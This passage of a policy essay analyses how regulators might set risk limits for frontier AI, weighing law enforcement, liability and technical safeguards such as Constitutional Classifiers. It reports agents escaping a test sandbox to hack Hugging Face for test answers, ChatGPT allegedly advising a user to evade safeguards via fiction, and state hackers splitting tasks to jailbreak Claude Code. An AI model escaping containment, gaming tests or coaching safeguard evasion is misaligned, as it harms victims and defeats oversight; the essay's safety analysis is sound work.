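Dropping the prohibition weakened the law more than changing the definition from 100 people to 50 strengthened it. Without the prohibition, the definition only determines which risks a developer must assess and write about. Large developers in both states must publish the thresholds they use, but they choose them. A one-in-a-billion chance of 51 deaths is presumably not "material" and a one-in-ten chance presumably is, and the law leaves everything in between to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means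 to check their claims.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a rule for release decisions. The Code is optional, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Under Commitment 4 of its safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to develop, sell or use it. Under Measure 4.1, they define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The Code's requirements for these criteria include no figure for deaths, damage or probability. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories are often expected to adopt at least state-of-the-art measures, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something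 less advanced. This is a standard for effort, so a company could meet it while the remaining risk was still high.

Under both SB 53 and the EU code, the acceptable level of risk depends mostly on thresholds that the companies set themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public document for both, and OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

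OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures are far higher than the Californian ones. The framework sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

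| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
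| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

The five-times figure measures the speed of research, and none of the thresholds specifies how likely severe harm must be. OpenAI applied the cyber levels this year. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, strengthened its protections, and then judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The capability threshold delayed the model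 and led to more safeguards, but the decision to release it depended on the word "sufficiently", which the framework does not define as a probability.

Anthropic's two weapons levels, one for known weapons and one for novel ones, closely match High and Critical in biology. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also distinguished enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats from enabling an expert to develop new ones.

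| Line | Size of harm | Probability | Who judges what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" | The developer, then a court if the state sued |
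| EU code | No number | No number | The developer, under criteria it has to specify |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Meaningful" or "significant" increase | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's weapons levels | No number in the description of the ability | No number | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 biology levels | "Severe" harm | No number | Google DeepMind |

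Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the commitments allowed companies to define these thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by estimates of risk. Most companies have asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and given less attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict if few people would misuse the capability. It also means nobody can say how much risk remains when a company follows its own rules perfectly.

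### Whether benefits may offset risks

In 2018 Google said it would proceed with an AI application that posed a material risk of harm only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Regulators in other industries have made similar comparisons. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity. Maritime regulators calculated how much economic benefit aviation provides for each death and applied the same ratio to shipping.

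The argument for counting benefits is that refusing to deploy a model can also lead to deaths. A model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software can help the hospital repair them before an attacker exploits them, and a model that is good at biology may speed up work on a vaccine. A risk limit that ignored benefits would allow the same risk to life for a slightly better chatbot as for a medical breakthrough.

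Opponents can reply that an engineered pandemic would kill many people who never used the model and never agreed to the exchange. The developer collects much of the benefit as revenue and bears little of the harm, so it will tend to overestimate the benefit and underestimate the harm. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its total benefits could seem to excuse almost any risk. The maritime method does not solve this, because revenue is a poor measure of benefits such as basic scientific discoveries.

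A regulator choosing between tiers is deciding only how widely to allow access to a model, whereas both sides tend to compare releasing it with not releasing it at all. OpenAI planned to give access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. If vetted defenders can already use those abilities, the only added benefit of opening them to everyone is to honest users who can't or won't go through the checks. There may be many such users, including small organisations with no security staff, but the added benefit is much smaller than the model's total value.

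The best rule seems to be a fixed ceiling on risk that applies however large the benefits are, with benefits weighed against risk only below it. This is roughly how the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") treats the cost of safety measures. An operator can refuse a measure that costs far too much for what it achieves, but only when the risk is already below an upper limit. Benefits lost to honest users would count as one of those costs. A regulator who rejects any fixed ceiling has to accept that a profitable enough model could justify even a large chance of a pandemic, and I doubt many would defend that in public.

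### Whether estimates of rare catastrophes are good enough

Engineers estimate whether an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from the failure rates of its parts and the ways they can fail together. They cannot measure this directly, because a billion flight-hours is more than 100,000 years in the air. Supporters of numerical limits for AI can therefore fairly say that regulators have long relied on estimates that nobody could check directly. Companies also accept some chance of disaster whenever they release a powerful model, whether or not they write it down, and critics can dispute the figure only if companies disclose it.

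The comparison with aviation is limited because an engineer can test a pump thousands of times, while an AI safety system also has to withstand attackers who look for ways around it. There are few past incidents from which to estimate how often AI would lead to mass harm, and experts have been badly wrong on easier questions, such as how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial. The trial's results exposed that error, but an estimate that a model adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic each year could be wrong by a factor of 100 for decades without anyone noticing.

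Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate between assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, and others would estimate how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. No single assessor could then easily steer the total, and the regulator could see which step the assessors were least sure about. But the errors still multiply, so if each of five assessors is too high by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too high by a factor of 32.

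Rough risk estimates can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of harm per year. If the plausible range for a model runs from one in ten million to one in a million, the regulator can be fairly comfortable even if the true risk is ten times higher than the top of that range. If the range runs from one in a million to one in 1,000, the estimate doesn't show whether the model is within the limit, and the regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse. It should act on the top of the range when the harm is irreversible. The middle is more reasonable when victims can recover, as they can from most fraud, because always acting on the worst case would block many useful models.

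A regulator should set numerical limits on risk now, use them to place the capability thresholds, and give risk estimates more weight as they improve. Better estimates depend on data about near misses and small-scale harm, as Koessler and colleagues argue. California's new reporting rules, in SB 53, will supply only some of this data. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report, three involve actual death, injury or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore usually not report an attack that a filter stopped at the last step.

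## Deciding whether law enforcement is enough

Once a regulator has set a limit on added risk, the least restrictive way to stay below it is to leave the model alone and rely on the police and the courts. Honest users lose nothing, and nobody has to guess in advance which requests are dangerous. The regulator needs to estimate how much harm would remain despite enforcement, which depends more on the type of crime than on the model.

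### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. It divides misuse into steps called the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. In an email scam, the capabilities include a model that writes convincing messages, a list of addresses and a bank account to receive the money. The harm happens when people read the messages and pay. The response is what the police, banks and lawmakers do next.

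Society can intervene at any step of a scam. A developer can train the model to refuse to write scam messages, and mail software can flag them before anyone opens them. Afterwards a court can jail the scammer. Rules about who bears the loss also give other companies a reason to prevent scams. American law, for example, generally limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised charges to $50, which encourages financial companies to invest in security. Governments can also fix the weaknesses that people exploit. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and partly as a result, the federal government's comment website now has tests to tell people from software.

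Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later steps because whoever acts there knows more. A developer who sees a question about the best ways to hack a certain network can't tell whether a thief or the network's own engineer asked it. Police investigating a break-in know what the suspect did with the answer, so they can act without obstructing the engineer.

This advantage has shrunk somewhat since 2023, when filters were so crude that an image generator refused to make a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how systems look for warning signs across long conversations and trained staff read flagged exchanges in context, but a developer still can't see what a user does away from the computer.

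Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability makes more sense when the later steps work badly, the possible harm is large, or the restriction barely affects honest users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Governments can hardly defend a city against them and would rather not depend on the threat of retaliation, so they try to stop the weapons from spreading.

### Six questions about enforcement

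Economists have long studied when courts can control a danger without a regulator. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that the answer depends on:

- whether the regulator or the people creating the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

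The first consideration often favours liability, because a company that understands its product can choose its own precautions. The next two weaken the case for it. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If victims could sue only half the time, the figure falls to $25 million. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that society generally does best with both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little about the risk and liability gives too weak an incentive.

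Shavell's subject is accidents. Criminal law can also deter people who have no money, since they can still go to prison, but only if the police can arrest them and they care about prison. Putting these points together gives a regulator six questions to ask about each crime that a model might assist:

1. Can investigators identify the offender?
2. Can they reach the offender with an arrest or a lawsuit?
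3. Does the prospect of punishment deter such people?
4. Is the damage from one offence limited?
5. Does the crime develop slowly enough for someone to interrupt it?
6. Can money or repairs make up for the damage?

The answers for some typical crimes are roughly these:

| Crime | Identify and reach the offender | Deter | Damage limited | Time to interrupt | Make up for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
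| Payment fraud within one country | Often | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Ransomware run from a country that won't extradite | Seldom | Weakly | Usually | Sometimes | Partly |
| Shooting by someone who expects to die | Only beforehand | No | To dozens of victims | Often | No |
| Spying by a foreign state | Seldom | Weakly | Varies | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Engineered pandemic | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Hardly | No |

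The fourth question, how much damage a single offence could do, matters most. If one offence could kill a million people, a police force that stops nine attackers out of ten is not good enough. When the damage is limited, strength in one part of law enforcement can make up for weakness in another. For example, the police can't deter someone who plans to die, but they may catch that person preparing. Compensation helps less than it seems to, because it only moves the loss from the victim to someone else.

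A model can also weaken enforcement by increasing the amount of crime. If fraudsters commit 10,000 frauds a year and the police can solve 1,000, each fraud carries a 10% risk of arrest. If AI raises the number of frauds to 100,000 and the police can still solve only 1,000, the risk falls to 1%. A regulator who relies on last year's arrest rate would overestimate how well the threat of punishment deters fraud.

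### Weighing a safeguard against the use it blocks

If enforcement leaves too much harm, the regulator has to consider restricting the model itself. Nearly every restriction also obstructs honest users, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as an equation:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

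Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

A result above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. The Targetedness Ratio should be taken from the paper's equation. The paper's prose inverts the ratio, putting the loss to honest use on top, so a better filter would get a lower score.

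When a regulator estimates the benefit of a filter, it should count only the harm that law enforcement would not prevent. Otherwise the estimate will include crimes that the police would have prevented anyway.

The two invented cases below assume that a blocked misuse does no harm and a blocked honest use loses all its value, so the last term of the equation is 1.

| | Fraud | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
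| Misuses | 1 per 1,000 uses | 1 per million uses |
| Harm of a misuse, relative to the value of a use | 100 times | 100 million times |
| Value Ratio | 0.1 | 100 |
| Misuses that the filter catches | 50% | 90% |
| Honest uses that it blocks by mistake | 10% | 1% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 5 | 90 |
| Result | 0.5 | 9,000 |

The fraud result is based on a million honest uses, each worth one unit, and 1,000 frauds that together do 100,000 units of harm. The filter prevents half of that harm, or 50,000 units, but it also blocks 100,000 honest uses, so it does twice as much harm as it prevents.

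The filter is not worth having partly because policing is good. Suppose the police and the courts already prevent 60% of the harm from fraud. Without them, the average fraud would count for 250 units instead of 100, and the result would rise from 0.5 to 1.25, enough to make the filter worth having. The result would also rise, from 0.5 to 5, if honest users could reword a mistakenly blocked request and lose only a tenth of its value. But this assumes that fraudsters could not get around the block in the same way, which is doubtful.

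The pathogen result is much less sensitive to the assumptions. Even if the regulator had overestimated the harm by a factor of 1,000, the result would still be 9.

A high result means that a model needs a filter, but the model may still be too dangerous to release with one. The pathogen filter misses 10% of misuses, which leaves an expected 10 million units of harm for every million honest uses. That harm is ten times the total value of the honest uses, so this model is not safe to release even with the filter.

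### Records, warrants and DNA orders

Criminal law already covers most of what a malicious user would do with a model. In the United States, breaking into a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison. The law often punishes attempts too, so the police can act before any damage is done.

Linking a crime to a user is harder. The developer of a hosted model can hand over its logs when the police present a warrant. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures that make outputs traceable because such measures have little or no effect on honest use. Keeping these logs reduces privacy, since the company stores everyone's conversations to help catch a few people. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so investigators depend on the suspect's devices and whatever traces the crime leaves. A model may therefore pass the six questions when hosted but fail them once anyone can download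 it.

Records also have to be kept until investigators can get a warrant. Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can require email and cloud companies to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and can renew the request. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The dispute was over keeping chat logs secret, so the ruling does not settle what the police can demand. Legislators could remove the doubt by writing a preservation rule for AI companies.

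For biological weapons, enforcement can also work through suppliers. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A suspicious order can alert the police before anyone has made a weapon, which makes a fast and irreversible crime somewhat easier to stop. Discussing AI-designed toxins, Anderljung and Hazell judge that similar controls, such as screening chemical synthesis orders, probably matter even more than restrictions on the AI. But DNA screening has long been largely voluntary in the United States. An attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, split an order between companies, or design a sequence that does not resemble any known pathogen's. A regulator who relies on screening should find out how many suppliers screen orders and how well they catch disguised ones.

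There is little evidence on how well enforcement works against AI-assisted crime, and much of it comes from developers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The company banned the accounts and gave technical details to the authorities, but unless the offender is arrested, they can switch to another company's model. Courts have convicted some offenders, including a 25-year-old man who received a suspended prison sentence in Tokyo in October 2024 for creating malicious software with the help of generative AI.

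Developers can report only the misuse they find, so their reports do not show what share of offenders escape detection. The reports also tend to end with the developer banning the user's account, but a regulator would want to know whether anyone went to prison. Developers and prosecutors would have to combine their records to produce an arrest rate. Until they do, the regulator should assume that AI has not made offenders any easier to catch.

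### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

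The threat of prison could not deter an attacker who was willing to die, so the police could have prevented the attack only by intervening beforehand. OpenAI had seen warning signs eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), writes that an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether to ban the user and whether to alert the police. They banned her but did not refer her to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public.

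British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. It also argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court had tested these claims when the province sued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

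What ChatGPT told her is also in dispute. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. If that is true, both the referral and the model's own safeguards failed. The judge has ordered OpenAI to release the logs on December 8, except for the parts about weapons and explosives, so the public may soon be able to check.

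OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025. The old criteria worked poorly because they required evidence of a nearly complete plan, and the police can do most when they hear about a plan early. Banning the user without a referral may have made things worse, because she learned that someone had noticed and moved to an account that OpenAI was not watching.

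Reporting users too readily could lead the police to investigate many innocent people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. If reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers and wrongly suspect one in 10,000 of everyone else, they will send the police 450 real cases and about 50,000 false ones. Officers would have to question roughly 110 innocent people for each attacker, and people with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with anything that could calm them down. A regulator could reduce these harms by having specialists assess flagged users first, as OpenAI says it does in difficult cases, and by letting the police start by quietly checking their own records, for example for earlier threats or access to guns.

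Leaving the threshold to each company is harder to defend. OpenAI weighs its users' privacy against the safety of people who never agreed to its terms, and it changed that balance without any law requiring it to. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). A useful law would state when a company must refer a case to law enforcement and require it to record its reasons whenever managers reject reviewers' recommendation to do so.

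### Foreign states

Police may know who a foreign government's hackers are and still be unable to arrest them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations worldwide and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the work.

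Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days or so, it banned accounts, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. This probably limited the damage, but some of the attacks had already succeeded. The case supports Anderljung and Hazell's point about context, since nobody could have recognised the campaign from one small task. It also shows the limits of relying on the later steps, because a government that wants its hackers to continue will not hand them over, and the hackers can resume with a model whose developer isn't watching.

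States can still punish each other with sanctions or expulsions, which may discourage some operations, but a regulator can't rely on these measures to limit the harm a new model adds. For state attackers, the decision should rest on how quickly the developer can detect an operation and how much damage the operation could do before then.

### Making developers pay

When the offender is dead or out of reach, victims can seek compensation from the developer, which is easy to find and usually has a lot of money. The developer also knows more about the model than anyone else. If it expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

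Several plaintiffs are now testing this idea against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without carelessness), public nuisance and other claims, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Victims of Tumbler Ridge, their families and witnesses have also sued. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 new suits in one week, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation.

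These cases show why victims may struggle to recover their losses. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel reports. Many of the witnesses and records are there, so the argument may be reasonable. But a developer could also defend itself in any court by pointing to others who might have prevented the crime, such as the police or schools. The harder it is to prove that the developer's mistake caused the harm, the less the developer expects to pay and the less it will spend on prevention.

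Liability is therefore most useful for harms that are common enough for courts to develop clear rules and small enough for a company to pay for. It may lead developers to make their chatbots respond more carefully to users in crisis. It gives far too little protection against a pandemic, which could cost more than any developer owns.

### Harm that no user intended

Deterrence assumes that a person decided to commit a crime. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

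*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports California's claim that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

If a person had done this, it would have been a serious crime. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to arrest. The incident also falls outside Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse, which excludes accidents. The threat of prison can't deter software, so the law can influence only the developer, which chose the models, the test and the precautions.

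On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

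California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, far too little to change how a company of OpenAI's size tests its models. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order would work much like regulation, but a judge would write it, and only after the damage had occurred.

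The case also shows how much enforcement depends on what the developer discloses. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also complains that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily limited documents. If these claims are true, outsiders could not have judged how often the agents escaped, and other potential victims would not have known to look for an intrusion. A company that expects its admissions to be used in a lawsuit has an incentive to record and disclose less. A legal duty to report every escape would reduce that incentive if concealing an escape carried a heavier penalty than the escape itself.

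The damage in July was fairly small, and a company of OpenAI's size could pay for it. Liability might be enough to control incidents like this one, if the courts hold the developer responsible. It would not be enough if the next group of agents disabled a hospital network or a power grid. The July incident also happened during testing, before public release, so a tier that regulates only public access would not have covered it. For models that can carry out such attacks unprompted, the regulator should require secure isolation and constant monitoring to be in place before the developer runs them, even inside the company.

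## Choosing technical safeguards

If the police and the courts leave too much risk, the next step is to restrict what the model will do. The developer of a hosted model can apply safeguards in training, when a request arrives, while the model answers, or later by examining the logs. Every safeguard uses computing power, reduces privacy or blocks some honest requests, so a regulator should start with the least burdensome and add stronger ones only while the risk stays above the limit.

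### Basic safeguards

Refusal training happens before release. The developer rewards the model for declining examples of harmful requests and for answering similar but harmless ones. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But because the model learns to refuse from examples, it can still comply with a harmful request that does not resemble them.

An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Simple filters look for certain words or use a small classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four large providers and finds that each uses a different design. Google lets business customers choose how strict to be about each of four kinds of harmful content. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure themselves, and OpenAI offers a free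 moderation service that a company can call before or after the model answers. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers and shows customers little of how they work. Any of these designs could satisfy a law that simply required "output filtering". An optional filter is useful to a shop that wants a polite chatbot, but a customer who wants to misuse the model can leave it off. For severe dangers, the law should therefore require a filter that customers can't switch off.

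Rate limits cap how much an account can use the model. Anthropic's limits range from 50 requests a minute for its first tier of customers to 4,000 for its fourth, according to Ansari. Such limits slow an attacker who needs volume, such as a fraudster writing to thousands of people, but do little to stop someone who needs only 20 good answers about a pathogen.

Logging lets the developer investigate misuse and suspend the account responsible. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90, though some OpenAI customers can opt out of storage. If someone spends six months planning an attack, most of the evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it. Suspension works only if the developer recognises the person when they come back, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case.

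### Which adversaries basic safeguards stop

Basic safeguards stop people who ask for something harmful directly and give up when the model refuses, which probably includes most impulsive users and many novices. They slow down moderately skilled attackers but don't reliably stop them, and they do little against states, sophisticated criminal groups or anyone else with expertise and patience.

Refusal training is especially weak on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts in one set of tests succeeded against a model with no other protection. The figure does not cover plain requests, which such a model would refuse much more often, but even a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

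Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling a model in use, and finds 13 adequate against users with low capability, six against users with medium capability and three against users with high capability, such as intelligence services. Ansari rates output filters and rate limits as adequate only against the least capable users.

Ansari based the ratings on published research and the providers' documentation, and did not try to break the safeguards. The ratings cover 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, a company that deploys it, a user, and someone who trains it further. Ansari rated each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each adversary. When in doubt, Ansari chose the lower rating, but generally rated the strongest provider's version and assumed that companies would finish some mechanisms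 they had only partly developed. The numbers therefore reflect what a regulator could demand, and a typical developer may offer much less.

A second person checked seven of the mechanisms, but only for how ready they were to use, so the adequacy ratings are one researcher's judgement. The steep decline from low to high capability is more believable than the exact counts. The counts also include mechanisms that don't block anything. For example, cryptographically signing an AI agent's actions is rated adequate even against states. It prevents a user from forging the record of what the agent did, but the user can still ask the agent to attack someone.

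Protection also depends heavily on the developer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) found that the cost of breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between frontier models. Attackers can choose the weakest suitable model, so a regulator should set a minimum standard for every hosted model in a tier.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A stronger filter uses a dedicated AI system trained to recognise one kind of danger. Anthropic has published detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. AI then generates example conversations from the rules, and the company trains the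 classifier on them.

The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in four steps:

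1. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness.
2. The system averages the score over a run of text, so that one alarming word does not trigger a refusal.
3. If the average is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
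4. The system combines the two scores, and stops the answer if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Reading the question and answer together helps because an answer can look harmless on its own. The probe takes little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token (a short piece of text), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

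| | Original system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | About 95% of the jailbreak attempts that would otherwise have succeeded | No comparable percentage; testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier judged a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, without affecting what users saw. Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87% from the original figure, but the new design accounts for little of that drop. The older design refused only 0.073% of traffic after Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it and adjusted its settings. The new design's main advantage is that it needs about 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt version.

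The evidence that the newer system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The rebuilt older system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect to find three or four in the 198,000 attempts on the newer system, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if it were no harder to break. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found jailbreaks that worked across many questions on an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

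An attacker who gets past a classifier may still get a less capable model. In one test, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another. A regulator can count this as some extra protection but shouldn't rely on it, because the loss varies so much between jailbreaks that an attacker may find one that lowers performance very little.

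Even a classifier that refuses only 0.05% of conversations affects many honest people. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is a serious attempt to make a weapon, the classifier will interrupt about 50,000 conversations a day to catch at most 100 real attempts. This is tolerable if honest users only lose an answer, but not if they also lose their accounts or have to explain themselves to the police. Suspensions and police referrals therefore need better evidence than a single refusal.

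### Monitoring over time and human review

A single conversation may not reveal what someone is planning. Monitoring across conversations looks for patterns in an account's history and tries to link accounts that the same person or group controls. These checks can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for the result. Anthropic, for example, supplements its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreak attempts afterwards.

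Checks that run after the model has answered can't undo the answer, so they are much more useful against some crimes than others. If hackers need two weeks to get through a company's network, detecting them on the second day could prevent most of the damage. A user trying to make a pathogen may already have the missing piece of information by the time they are detected. The developer can still use monitoring to find the jailbreak that the classifier missed and retrain the classifier.

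Human reviewers can judge context better than simple filters, but they are slow and expensive, and have to read private conversations. If each of the 50,000 interrupted conversations above took five minutes to review, the service would need about 520 people working eight-hour days. Developers therefore have to rank cases by severity, and reviewers will never see most of the minor ones.

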